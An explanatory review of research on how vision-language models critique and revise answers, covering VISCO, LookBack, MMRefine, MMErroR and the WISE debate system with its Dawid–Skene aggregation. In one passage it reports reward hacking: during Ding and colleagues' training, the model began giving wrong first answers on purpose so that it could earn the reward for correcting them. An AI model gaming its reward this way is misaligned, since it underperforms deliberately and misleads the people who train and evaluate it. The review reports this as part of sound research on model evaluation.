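LOCI also beat a vote over ten answers with access to the same cropping tools, which scored 89.7% and used slightly more tokens. On 191 questions, that lead is about six correct answers, and the drop caused by the Locator's text is about ten.

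## VISCO: human critiques compared with model critiques

Revision after criticism can fail because the critic misses the error or because the revising model can't use a sound critique. Scores before and after revision, such as those for Critic-V, don't separate the two causes. *VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) separates them by having VLMs correct the same answers twice, once with human critiques and once with their own. It tested 24 models, the strongest being GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the scores describe the VLMs of 2024.

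### The labelled answers

GPT-4o and six open VLMs from the InternVL2 and LLaVA-v1.6 families answered questions from 18 existing datasets, writing up to five sentences of reasoning and a final answer for each question. Some of these datasets test reasoning, such as in maths and science, and others test perception, such as reading text in a picture or judging where objects are. Wu and colleagues treated each sentence as one reasoning step. Three computer science students marked the wrong steps and explained in writing what was wrong with each.

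The dataset has 1,645 question-answer pairs with 5,604 steps, of which 1,346 are wrong. The final answer is wrong in 502 pairs. In another 179 pairs the final answer is right despite a faulty step, and the other 964 contain no error.

Each critique, whether by a person or a model, contains a verdict on each reasoning step, an explanation of each supposed error, and a verdict on the final answer. The correcting model receives the critique with the image, the question and the original reasoning, and then answers again. Wu and colleagues call it "self-improvement" when a model uses its own critiques, but most of the answers it criticises came from other models. The set-up is therefore close to a debate in which one agent reads another's answer, criticises it and replaces it.

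### Scoring critiques and corrections

The critique score combines three F1 scores. An F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where *P* is the share of the critic's objections that are justified and *R* is the share of actual errors that it objects to. F1a measures verdicts on final answers and F1s verdicts on steps. F1e also covers steps, but an objection counts as justified only if its explanation matches the human one. GPT-4o decides whether they match, and it agreed with the researchers' own judgement in 80 of 100 cases. The critique score, called VISCore, is the geometric mean of the three:

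VISCore = (F1a · F1s · F1e)^(1/3).

GPT-4o's F1 scores are 63.0, 57.2 and 39.8, with a geometric mean of 52.4. Qwen2-VL-7B's are 43.0, 30.6 and 7.8, with a geometric mean of 21.7. Qwen2-VL-7B's ordinary average would be higher, at 27.1, because the geometric mean penalises a critic that gets some verdicts right but can't explain them. The geometric mean also matched people's preferences between pairs of critiques better than the ordinary average did.

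A critic that called every final answer wrong would catch all 502 errors and be correct 30.5% of the time, giving it an F1a of 46.8. Qwen2-VL-7B scores below that, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B, which is ten times larger, scores 47.1.

Wu and colleagues report the correction gain, PCR − NCR, which gives both rates equal weight although the dataset has more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. Suppose a model repairs 40% of the wrong answers (PCR) and spoils 20% of the right ones (NCR). Its gain is +20, but accuracy falls from 69.5% to 67.8% because the model has repaired about 201 of 502 wrong answers and spoiled about 229 of 1,143 right ones. With these counts, accuracy rises only if PCR is more than 2.3 times NCR.

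### Gains with each kind of critique

| Model | Gain with human critiques | Gain with its own critiques | Critique score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 2.3 | −17.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.8 | 5.5 | 21.7 |
| InternVL2-76B | 72.7 | 11.7 | 26.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 33.4 | −10.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 31.5 | −2.1 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 58.9 | 15.4 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 | 45.0 |
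| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 25.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 | 52.4 |

The gain limits how much accuracy can change but doesn't determine the exact change. With human critiques, GPT-4o's gain was 76.2, so its accuracy rose by between 14 and 23 points. With its own critiques, its gain was 28.8, so its accuracy could have risen by at most 8.8 points, and would have fallen if revision made more than 22.5% of its right answers wrong. For Qwen2-VL-7B, whose gain was 5.5, accuracy would have fallen if revision made more than 4.3% of its right answers wrong. A negative gain always means lower accuracy on this dataset.

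Wu and colleagues conclude that writing good critiques is the main bottleneck. This fits GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which correct most errors once a person has pointed them out, but not DeepSeek-VL-7B, which gained almost nothing even from human critiques. A model's score as a critic also poorly predicts how well it will revise. Qwen2-VL-72B is a better critic than InternVL2-76B, but it made much less use of human critiques and lost accuracy when revising with its own. It also made less use of human critiques than the Qwen model a tenth of its size.

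Training a model as a critic can improve both critique and correction. LLaVA-Critic-72B, trained from LLaVA-OneVision-72B, has a higher critique score than that model and far larger gains with both human critiques and its own. In the 7B versions, the same training raised the critique score from 7.5 to 20.0, but the gain with the model's own critiques fell from −9.1 to −11.4.

The verdicts on final answers in the human critiques started from the datasets' answer keys, which no critic has in a real debate, and annotators then checked these verdicts. The verdicts indicate which answers the correcting model should leave alone, and the explanations can also reveal the right value. The gains with human critiques are therefore best read as an upper limit, since the feedback was nearly perfect.

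The human critique score of 86.5 has the same problem. It comes from one trained annotator who worked on 265 pairs and had the correct answers, which explains the perfect score on final answers. The annotator scored 90.6 on steps and 71.4 on explanations, while GPT-4o scored 57.2 and 39.8. The gap would probably be smaller if GPT-4o also had the answers.

The gains with the models' own critiques may also come partly from answering the question again. When Wu and colleagues removed the reasoning from the original responses, leaving only the final answer to critique, GPT-4o's gain fell only from 28.8 to 26.4 and Claude's stayed at 25.6. Finding the faulty step therefore seems to have contributed little. But with human critiques, adding verdicts and explanations for each step consistently increased the gain.

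### How the models' critiques fail

Wu and colleagues identified three common failures, one of which is weak criticism of perception. GPT-4o's critique score is 55.7 on reasoning tasks and 46.8 on perception tasks, whereas the human annotator scored 84.6 on reasoning and 88.5 on perception. In a manual review of 100 faulty critiques, faulty perception alone caused 38% of the failures on reasoning tasks, and faulty perception and reasoning together caused another 22%. In one case, the original answer misread values in the image and the critic accepted them.

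Models also reject too few answers. Of the final answers, 30.5% are wrong, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected about 24% of them, InternVL2-26B 11.1% and LLaVA-v1.6-34B only 5.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training data in which the model usually agrees with the user. In a debate, a critic that rejects as few answers as InternVL2-26B or LLaVA-v1.6-34B would let most errors pass.

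The last failure is assuming that an early error spreads to everything after it. In one example, step 5 builds on step 3 and is correct, but the critic rejects it because step 4 is wrong. To test this, Wu and colleagues had a language model insert an error into the middle sentence of otherwise correct reasoning. The critics then rejected many more of the untouched sentences, especially the later ones. A reviser that follows such a critique may discard sound reasoning.

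### LookBack

Wu and colleagues' remedy, LookBack, has the critic check the image before it judges the reasoning. It needs no training and has four steps.

1. The model turns each reasoning step into questions about the facts that the step takes from the image.
2. It adds the original question to the list.
3. It answers every question from the image, without the reasoning in its prompt.
4. It writes the critique with all the questions and answers in its prompt.

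In the dinner-table example, the sentence "each of the four places has a fork" might become the question "Is there a fork at the place by the window?" The VLM then has to check one spot instead of assessing a plausible sentence. Keeping the reasoning out of step 3 matters because LOCI's Critic accepted bad evidence when it received the Locator's explanations.

| Model | Critique score | Answers rejected (%) | Correction gain |
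| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2-8B | 23.3 → 30.7 | 13.7 → 32.0 | 5.5 → 11.7 |
| InternVL2-26B | 25.2 → 38.7 | 11.1 → 31.4 | 6.0 → 14.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 → 55.5 | 24.2 → 33.6 | 24.9 → 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.2 → 57.7 | 24.1 → 33.2 | 28.8 → 34.9 |

All four models came to reject about as many answers as were wrong. The critique score rose by an average of 13.4 points on perception tasks and 7.1 on reasoning tasks, although Gemini improved more on reasoning. The smaller gain on reasoning is expected, because checking individual facts can't reveal a bad inference from true ones. The extracted questions can also lose context. In an item with four images, the reasoning mentioned a blue car in the first image, but the question asked only about "the blue car", and the critique was wrong.

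In step 2 of LookBack, the model answers the original question from scratch, and that answer is in its prompt when it writes the critique. Some of the extra gain in correction may therefore come from a second attempt at the question, the same leakage that affects Critic-V. LookBack also needs several more model calls per answer, and Wu and colleagues don't compare it with a vote.

### Critique on later benchmarks

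*MMRefine* (Paik, Kim and Im, 2025) divided correction into smaller stages. It tested 17 VLMs, also from 2024, on 800 worked solutions to 200 maths problems, half of which included an image. The models had to find the first error, correct it and finish the solution from there. GPT-4o detected an error in 84% of the faulty solutions, corrected it in 43% and reached a flawless solution in 29%, so most of its failures on these came after detection. It also reported an error in 7% of the correct solutions.

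Paik and colleagues' overall score is the rate of full repairs minus the rate of false alarms, so it resembles the correction gain and has the same weakness. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 23.1 and GPT-4o 22.5. Gemini repaired 45% of the faulty solutions and raised false alarms on 22% of the correct ones. It scored 45.1 on text-only problems and −8.8 on problems with images. When Paik and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.2-11B review their own MathVista answers, accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +0.7 points. GPT-4o was also the benchmark's judge and agreed with human judgements only 72% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

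More recent models are fairly good at judging whether an answer is right. In *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025), models judged 4,471 answers to a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini was correct 90.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.5%, GPT-4o 83.0% and the small open model Gemma-3-4B 54.6%.

The benchmark is less informative about written critiques. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score models' critiques against references that GPT-4o wrote with the correct answers in its prompt. They assigned the references a score of 8 out of 10 to represent human quality, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 8.5. This doesn't show that Gemini criticises better than a person, because no person wrote the references and longer critiques tended to score higher. Scores were lower when the task was to correct poor or middling answers. On that task, o4-mini scored 6.2, down from 7.9 for ordinary critiques,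 and Gemini scored 7.8.

Models from late 2025 and early 2026 still struggle to explain errors. For *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,997 chains of reasoning with exactly one error each, which human experts then checked. Each VLM had to classify the error as one of four kinds: misreading the image, misunderstanding the question, applying wrong knowledge or reasoning badly. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly in 66.7% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 64.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 61.0%, while human experts scored between 76% and 90%.

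Shi and colleagues then added the option "no error", which was always wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 61.4% and GPT-5.2's to 58.5%, while Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 39.5% to 18.1%. This suggests that the tendency to accept faulty reasoning has weakened in the strongest models but remains strong in some others. Because every chain contains an error, the test can't measure how often these models would reject correct reasoning.

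### Asking a model to reconsider

The simplest kind of revision uses no outside critic. *Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested it on three small VLMs, which answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and then reviewed their answers. Four review prompts asked the models, respectively, to find problems with their answer, look for missed details, reconsider the context, and check their understanding of the whole scene. Accuracy fell in 70 of the 72 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. Even with the prompt about missed details, which worked best overall, MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 fell from 61.7% to 48.5% on RealWorldQA, a test on everyday photographs, and to 42.6% after two more rounds.

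These models changed right answers too readily, whereas those in VISCO objected too rarely. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. VISCO's prompt is a neutral question about whether each step is correct, while an instruction to find problems implies that there are some. A stronger instruction to criticise may therefore lead to more objections without making them more accurate.

Even the successful corrections were sometimes luck. A model that randomly changes a wrong answer to a four-option question will be right one time in three. He and colleagues describe a model that, when asked to reconsider a picture without a teapot, suggested that one might be behind the woman. In another case, a model corrected its count of chairs from two to three but got their colours wrong.

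He and colleagues then used the same kind of revisions as training data. They collected cases in which a revision had changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, and used DPO, the method used to train Critic-V's Critic, to make the right answer more likely than the wrong one. They trained each model on 738 to 4,797 pairs of its own answers.

The four models they trained gained an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points across eight benchmarks. Ordinary training on the right answers alone produced at least half of each gain, so the contrast with wrong answers added less than a point. He and colleagues describe the method as learning without external feedback, but sorting the pairs requires an answer key. Most of the benchmarks also supplied training questions, though not the ones used for testing. Scores also rose on RealWorldQA and AI2D, which supplied none. These gains are in first answers,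 so they don't show that the models became better at revising.

Some newer models hardly change their answers when asked to reconsider. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, added the word "Wait" after the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model trained for long reasoning. The model corrected 0.3% of all answers and changed 0.2% from right to wrong, leaving accuracy at about 80%. With "Alternatively", it corrected none and changed 0.3% from right to wrong. This did much less harm than the collapse in He and colleagues' experiments, but it leaves almost no useful revisions for reinforcement learning to reward.

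Ding and colleagues therefore built the examples themselves. During training, a related model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, writes eight responses to each question, each containing a first and a second attempt. The method can pair any first attempt with any second, which gives 64 pairs, and it favours those in which the first is wrong and the second is right.

In a trial without these pairs, the reward was 1.0 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.75 for being right both times. After about 200 training steps, the model began to earn the higher reward by giving wrong first answers and then correcting them. Ding and colleagues prevented this by initially training only the second attempt and treating the first as fixed.

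The finished model averaged 71.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 62.2% before training and 70.7% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. With the constructed pairs removed, it reached 67.4%. So most of the improvement over the starting model comes from reinforcement learning in general. Learning to correct adds about one percentage point over the best ordinary method, and each training step takes 0.72 times as long.

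### Which kinds of feedback work

Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, varied the feedback while keeping the task the same. A VLM had to name the object in a marked region of a crowded scene. They used 100 images from the main dataset, ADE20k, which had 150 possible names. The models are now old, but the comparison covers feedback ranging from a bare request for review to the correct answer.

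| Feedback | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ViP-LLaVA-13B | CogVLM | GPT-4V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.9 | 35.9 | 16.0 | 40.4 |
| Request to review and refine | 28.5 | 25.7 | 9.1 | 23.0 |
| Model's own yes/no check | 40.3 | 36.5 | 18.6 | 42.4 |
| True right/wrong signal | 53.2 | 53.1 | 22.1 | 53.3 |
| Correct name | 94.8 | 75.0 | 77.0 | not tested |

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The requests for review ran for three rounds. The yes/no checks and true signals ran for up to five rounds with the open models and three with GPT-4V. The correct name was given once.

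In the yes/no check, the same VLM receives the image again with the object cropped out or marked, and answers whether the proposed name fits. If it answers no, the first prompt runs again with that verdict added. Otherwise the loop ends. Like LookBack, the check replaces a general review with a narrow question and another look at the image. CogVLM's F1 score for detecting errors rose from 21.9 with a plain request for review to as much as 40.7 with the check. On a second dataset, COCO, the check raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.5 points. Liao and colleagues did not compare it with a vote over repeated answers.

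The true right/wrong signal shows how much the models could gain from a perfect verifier. It protects every right answer, so NCR is practically zero, and it lets the model retry the others. Accuracy still reached only about 53% for the best models, because a model told that its answer is wrong still has to find the right name. Some models failed even with the correct name in the prompt. ViP-LLaVA, for example, still got a quarter of the objects wrong, a failure similar to DeepSeek-VL-7B's with human critiques.

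An experiment by Shi and colleagues on 200 MMErroR questions suggests what critiques for newer models should contain. Unlike VISCO's main comparison, it includes a control in which the model answers directly, without any earlier reasoning or critique.

| Information in the prompt | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and image only | 81.0 | 80.0 | 73.0 |
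| Plus the faulty reasoning | 82.5 | 80.5 | 74.0 |
| Plus which step is wrong | 84.0 | 82.0 | 75.5 |
| Faulty reasoning plus the kind of error | 90.5 | 89.5 | 76.5 |

Naming the faulty step helped by only about 1.5 points, even though it also reveals that the reasoning is unsound. Naming the kind of error helped the two stronger models by 8 to 9 points compared with giving them only the faulty reasoning, possibly because it indicates whether to re-examine the image, reread the question or check a fact. The labels in this experiment were correct by design, but in a debate the critic would have to supply them. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on the benchmark, gets the kind of error wrong in a third of cases even when the presence of an error is already established.

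## WISE: separate solvers and reviewers from different model families

Wu and colleagues found with VISCO that good critics are not always good at revising, so a debate might do better with different models in the two roles. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, in which some agents answer and others review the answers. The reviewers can include language models that don't process images. A statistical method then estimates each agent's reliability without an answer key and uses the estimates to choose the final answer.

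The closest earlier method is ReConcile, which Chen, Saha and Bansal proposed in 2023. Different language models answer a question, state their confidence, and revise their answers over several rounds. A confidence-weighted vote then decides the final answer. Cherian and colleagues see several problems with using ReConcile on image questions. VLMs are often confident even when they hallucinate, and some models answer well but criticise badly, or the reverse. ReConcile also assumes that all agents handle images about equally well, and the number of messages grows with the square of the number of agents.

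### A round of WISE

WISE has three roles. Solvers are VLMs that answer the question, and Reflectors critique and grade the answers. The Orchestrator is a language model that turns the feedback into instructions, without access to the image or the problem. One model can be both a Solver and a Reflector, and in many of the experiments every model was both.

1. Each Solver describes the image in enough detail for a model without access to it, then solves the problem and gives an answer.
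2. Each Reflector reviews each Solver's response separately. Its prompt says not to solve the problem but to check whether the reasoning is consistent and the answer correct. It writes feedback and gives a grade of 0 (wrong), 1 (unable to confirm) or 2 (correct). If a review fails, the system records −1 and ignores its feedback.
3. The debate stops if all Solvers agree and all Reflectors approve. Otherwise, the orchestrator summarises the feedback for each Solver and adds challenge questions, which usually ask the Solver to re-examine part of the image.
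4. Each Solver gets the problem and image again, along with its own last response, the summary and the questions. It then writes a new answer.

A Solver does not receive the other Solvers' responses, so it learns of them only if a review mentions them. The first experiments allowed up to eight rounds.

In one published transcript, flawed reviews still led to a correct answer. The puzzle shows five semicircles side by side in a rectangle 41.5 units wide and 7.5 high. The largest stands on its flat side and touches the top edge, so its radius is 7.5 and it takes up 15 units of the width. Labels give the gap above three of the others, and the task is to find the gap above the remaining one. OpenAI's o4-mini allowed the largest semicircle only 7.5 units of width and calculated a gap of 0.25, which was not among the options. The model then changed the height of the rectangle and chose 5.75.

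All three Reflectors (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and the text-only o1-mini) graded this answer 0 and criticized the changed height. None of them identified the original mistake. GPT-4.1 endorsed it, and o1-mini added the false claim that the rectangle should be 41.5 units high. But one of the orchestrator's questions was what the diameter of the big semicircle should be, and in the next round o4-mini gave the correct answer, 4.0.

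Challenge questions also helped in a controlled test on the youngest pupils' problems from SMART-840, a set of 840 problems from a mathematics competition for school grades 1 to 12. When the orchestrator only summarised the feedback, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 4.0 points. That is about four answers if this subset has 120 problems, as the scores suggest. Replacing GPT-4o as orchestrator with the much smaller Phi-4 lowered accuracy by at most one point.

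The orchestrator doesn't have the problem itself, so it can also ask misleading questions. In a shorter workshop version of *WISE*, Cherian, Lohit and Peng (2026) illustrate the method with a puzzle about how many pieces a cut ribbon makes. The answer choices range from 9 to 13, but one of the orchestrator's questions suggests there might be only 7.

Reflectors can also approve incompatible answers, since they grade each response separately. One question asked for the third segment of a pie chart, counting anticlockwise from the darkest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted the darkest segment as the first and answered 18%, while o4-mini started with the next one and correctly answered 20%. Both models also served as Reflectors, and each gave both answers a 2. The debate continued only because the Solvers disagreed, and Claude changed its answer in the fourth round.

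### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The debate can produce the right answer but still rank it second. In one SMART-840 puzzle, solvers see a picture of four fire-escape ladders and must find the height of the shortest, given the heights of the other three. The options are 12, 14, 16, 20 and 22. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 debated the puzzle for four rounds. None of them chose the correct answer, D (20), in the first round, so a first-round vote could not have selected it. D appeared in later rounds, but C (16) still ranked highest at the end. WISE's aggregation then put D first by accounting for each agent's error rates.

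The aggregation extends a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 and that crowdsourcing researchers use to combine labels from workers of unknown reliability. For each worker *j*, the method estimates a table of probabilities p(j, b | a), the chance that the worker answers *b* when the right answer is *a*. If three workers answer b₁, b₂ and b₃, then

P(a is right) ∝ ζ(a) · p(1, b₁ | a) · p(2, b₂ | a) · p(3, b₃ | a),

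where ζ(a) is the share of problems whose right answer is *a*. Both the right answers and the tables are unknown at first, so the method alternates between them. It typically starts by treating the majority answers as right and counts how often each worker deviates from them. It uses the resulting tables to recalculate the probability of each answer, then recalculates the tables, and continues until the numbers settle.

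This example uses Cherian and colleagues' SMART-840 tables, averaged over rounds. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3 answer A, GPT-4.1 answers E, and all five options are equally common.

| If the right answer is | Claude answers A | Gemma answers A | GPT-4.1 answers E | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.0113 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.0162 |

A majority vote returns A. The method selects E, giving it a probability of about 56% against 39% for A, because GPT-4.1 rarely answers E when A is right.

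This result depends on rates for particular letters, which mean little in a multiple-choice test because the order of the options is arbitrary. If the calculation instead uses each model's average reliability (0.56, 0.61 and 0.86) and spreads its errors evenly over the other letters, A wins narrowly.

WISE also estimates how likely each Reflector is to give each grade, depending on the grade the response deserved. GPT-4.1 was a strict reviewer. It almost never gave a 2 to a response that deserved a 0, and it gave a 2 to only 41% of the responses that deserved one. WISE then uses these estimates to correct both the answers and the grades.

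Cherian and colleagues describe this as joint estimation, but their formula is a product of two separate parts, one for the Solvers and one for the Reflectors, so the grades don't affect the Solvers' estimated error rates. Only the last step combines answers and grades. It adds up the corrected grades for each answer, giving later rounds more weight. In a debate of *k* rounds, a grade from round *r* has weight r / (k(k + 1)). With four rounds, the weights are 1/20, 2/20, 3/20 and 4/20.

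Another SMART-840 puzzle shows the effect of these weights. It asks how many small triangles would turn a star-like shape made of 36 triangles into a hexagon, and the right answer is D (18). The table lists the total grades from all three Reflectors before any correction.

| Round | Solvers' answers | Grades for B (12) | Grades for D (18) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B, B, B | 11 | 0 | 1/20 |
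| 2 | D, C, E | 0 | 0 | 2/20 |
| 3 | B, B, A | 4 | 0 | 3/20 |
| 4 | D, B, D | 2 | 10 | 4/20 |
| Unweighted total | | 17 | 10 | |
| Weighted total | | 1.55 | 2.00 | |

Without the weights, B would have won. The Solvers had also agreed on B in the first round, and the debate continued only because some Reflectors rejected their solutions. The weighting is based on the assumption that answers improve from round to round, so it would favor the wrong answer if agents abandoned a correct one during the debate.

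The estimated error rates measure agreement with the group, not accuracy. On SMART-840, the method estimates GPT-4.1's reliability at 86%, although GPT-4.1 alone answers 61% of the problems correctly and the whole system only 68%. On a harder set, SMART-840++, it estimates o4-mini's reliability at 86% in a debate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a debate with the same two Solvers was right only 24% of the time. If most of the models misread images in the same way, the method will treat their shared error as correct and rate a model that reads the images correctly as less reliable.

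The method also needs many problems with the same fixed options, so it can't estimate error rates from one question and doesn't work for free-form answers. In the 2026 version, Cherian and colleagues estimate separate rates for each agent in each round, which allows for a model that becomes more reliable after feedback. Since many debates end early, the estimates for later rounds are based on fewer problems.

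### Results and where the gains come from

The main comparison uses SMART-840, where each problem has five options and nearly 30% of the problems have no image. The three-model debates use GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3, and in WISE each model is both Solver and Reflector.

| Method | With image | Text only | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, one answer | 48.2 | 88.2 | 60.6 |
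| GPT-4.1, self-consistency | 48.6 | 90.3 | 63.2 |
| ReConcile, three models | 50.9 | 90.1 | 62.0 |
| WISE, same three models | 55.8 | 91.4 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.2, one answer | 65.0 | 95.9 | 72.0 |
| WISE, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.6 | 98.2 | 77.4 |

WISE's lead over ReConcile is probably smaller than the 6.1 points in the overall scores. The lead is 4.9 points on problems with images and 1.3 on the others, so the overall lead must fall between those two figures if both methods answered the same problems. Combining the subset scores gives a lead of about 4 points, which matches the paper's appendix. GPT-4.1 with self-consistency, a single model, is a stronger baseline than ReConcile.

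Cherian and colleagues also applied simpler aggregation rules to the same debates, which helps separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the aggregation.

| Rule applied to the debate | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 3 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 63.9 | 75.4 |
| Original Dawid–Skene method | 65.3 | 72.7 |
| Vote weighted by grade and round | 66.2 | 75.6 |
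| Full WISE aggregation | 68.1 | 77.4 |

With the three older models, a majority vote over the debate scores only 0.7 points more than self-consistency with GPT-4.1 alone. The other 4.2 points of WISE's lead come from its aggregation. Part of that gain depends on the reviews, because their grades serve as weights. In the other multiple-choice experiments, the full aggregation beat a majority vote by 1.2 to 2.5 points. In one of these experiments, the original Dawid–Skene method scored slightly higher than WISE's extension (62.6% against 62.3%).

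The paper doesn't apply the Dawid–Skene method to independent answers from the same three models, which would be an important control. If that also scored about 68%, the exchange of criticism would be unnecessary. The closest test was a vote over eight independent answers from each of four models, the same three plus the small Qwen2.5-VL. It scored 56.6%, below GPT-4.1 alone, probably because the weaker models had as many votes as the strongest. This result supports weighting the models, whether or not they debate.

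With GPT and Claude models, accuracy rose from about 55% in the first round of debate to 65% in the third. But since GPT-4.1 alone scores 60.6%, about half of this rise only brings the group up to the level of its best member. Cherian and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers the reviews corrected and how many right answers they made wrong.

WISE's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of its reviewers. With GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both solvers and reviewers, WISE scored 67.7%, and adding Gemma 3 raised this by only 0.4 points. When GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Phi-4 reviewed the same two solvers, the score dropped to 61.7%, less than GPT-4.1 achieved with self-consistency.

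The newer pair scores 77.4%, which is 5.4 points above GPT-5.2 alone, and a majority vote over the debate accounts for 3.4 of those points. Neither model has a self-consistency baseline, so repeated sampling might explain some of the gain. The 2026 version also lists a ReConcile score of 73.1%, but ReConcile used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and o4-mini, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the models.

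On VisualPuzzles, a set of 1,168 visual reasoning problems with four options each, WISE scored 59.8% with o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemma 3. The best of these models alone, o4-mini, has a published score of 57.0% but scored 53.3% when Cherian and colleagues ran it. The lower score is the fairer comparison because it came from the same set-up as the WISE result. A majority vote over the debate scored 57.3%. The median human scores 75%.

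EvoChart-QA has 320 difficult questions about charts, with short free-form answers. GPT-4o scored 39.1% alone, Gemma 3 29% and Qwen2.5-VL 19.6%. Together they scored 52.6%, 13.5 points above GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini together scored 75.4%, nearly 20 points above earlier published results, but much of that lead may come from using stronger models. The Dawid–Skene step does not apply here, and weighting by grade and round added only one point over a majority vote.

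### SMART-840++ and mixed models

SMART-840++ tests whether the models can solve new versions of known puzzles. Cherian and colleagues chose 55 image puzzles from SMART-840 and wrote programs that redraw them with new numbers, shapes and colours and calculate the answers. Each puzzle has three versions at each of five difficulty levels, for a total of 825 versions. Higher levels use the same solution method but have more in the picture, such as a 10 × 10 grid instead of a 3 × 3 one.

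| Models | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 17.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 18.1 |
| GPT-4.1 debating with itself | 18.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet debating with itself | 17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.9 |
| o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reviewed by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini | 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL | 18.8 |

Random guessing would score 20%, so only the two debates that paired Claude with an OpenAI model did better than chance. A majority vote over the debate between GPT-4.1 and Claude scored 24.8%, so most of that debate's gain did not depend on the special aggregation. This gain is the paper's best evidence for mixing models, although Li and colleagues reported a less favourable result for mixed groups in M3MAD-Bench.

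Scores this low are hard to interpret. Two models that only guessed could not do better together, so either each can solve some of the puzzles or something else, such as responses without a valid option, lowered their individual scores. The scores also hardly depend on difficulty. GPT-4.1 scores 16.0% at the easiest level and 15.4% at the hardest, yet it solves 48.2% of the original image problems. It may have learned some originals from its training data, or the 55 chosen puzzles may be unusually hard. The paper doesn't give the models' scores on the 55 originals, which would help decide between these explanations.

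### Reviewers without access to the image

WISE can use text-only reviewers because every Solver describes the image in words. GPT-4o scored 47.7% on SMART-840 as the only Solver and its own reviewer, and 51.5% with the text-only models o1-mini and Phi-4 as reviewers. Cherian and colleagues conclude that text-only models are useful reviewers in multimodal debates.

The improvement came mostly from problems without images, where accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.6%. On problems with images, it rose only from 38.4% to 39.7%. Problems with images make up about 70% of the set but contributed only about one point to the overall gain, while text-only problems contributed about three. The comparison also changes more than access to the image, because it replaces one reviewer with two, and o1-mini is trained for long reasoning.

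A text-only reviewer can find a wrong calculation, a step that does not follow, a misunderstood question or an answer that contradicts the Solver's own description. In the semicircle puzzle, o1-mini could tell from the text alone that o4-mini had changed a measurement without good reason. But if the image shows three forks and the Solver describes four and answers four, the reviewer cannot detect the error. It might even make matters worse by approving a consistent account of a misread image. A judge without access to the image has the same limitation.

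In one experiment in the 2026 version, none of the agents had the image. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the SMART-840 problems for grades 5 and 6, first alone and then in a WISE debate.

| Input | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | WISE with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original images | 51.4 | 55.9 | 65.3 |
| No images | 41.6 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Unrelated images | 43.8 | 41.8 | 47.9 |
| Captions by GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
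| Captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 59.4 |

The debate scored 9.4 points more than the better model alone when the models had the images, but only one point more when they didn't. The individual models did almost as well with captions as with images, but captions reduced the debate's advantage to 0 and 5.2 points. This is probably because a Solver with the image can check it again when a question points to a detail, whereas a caption contains only what its writer chose to mention. Cherian and colleagues conclude that WISE's gains depend on access to the images. The subset seems to have about 150 problems, so 9.4 points is a difference of about 14 answers.

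### Cost

For *N* Solvers, *M* Reflectors and *K* rounds, Cherian and colleagues give the maximum number of model calls as

K(M + N + MN).

With three Solvers and three Reflectors, one round takes 3 + 3 + 9 = 15 calls, and eight rounds would take 120. The MN term is the largest because every Reflector reviews every Solver's answer. The procedure as described needs N answers, MN reviews and N summaries from the orchestrator, or 2N + MN calls per round. This gives the same total when M = N.

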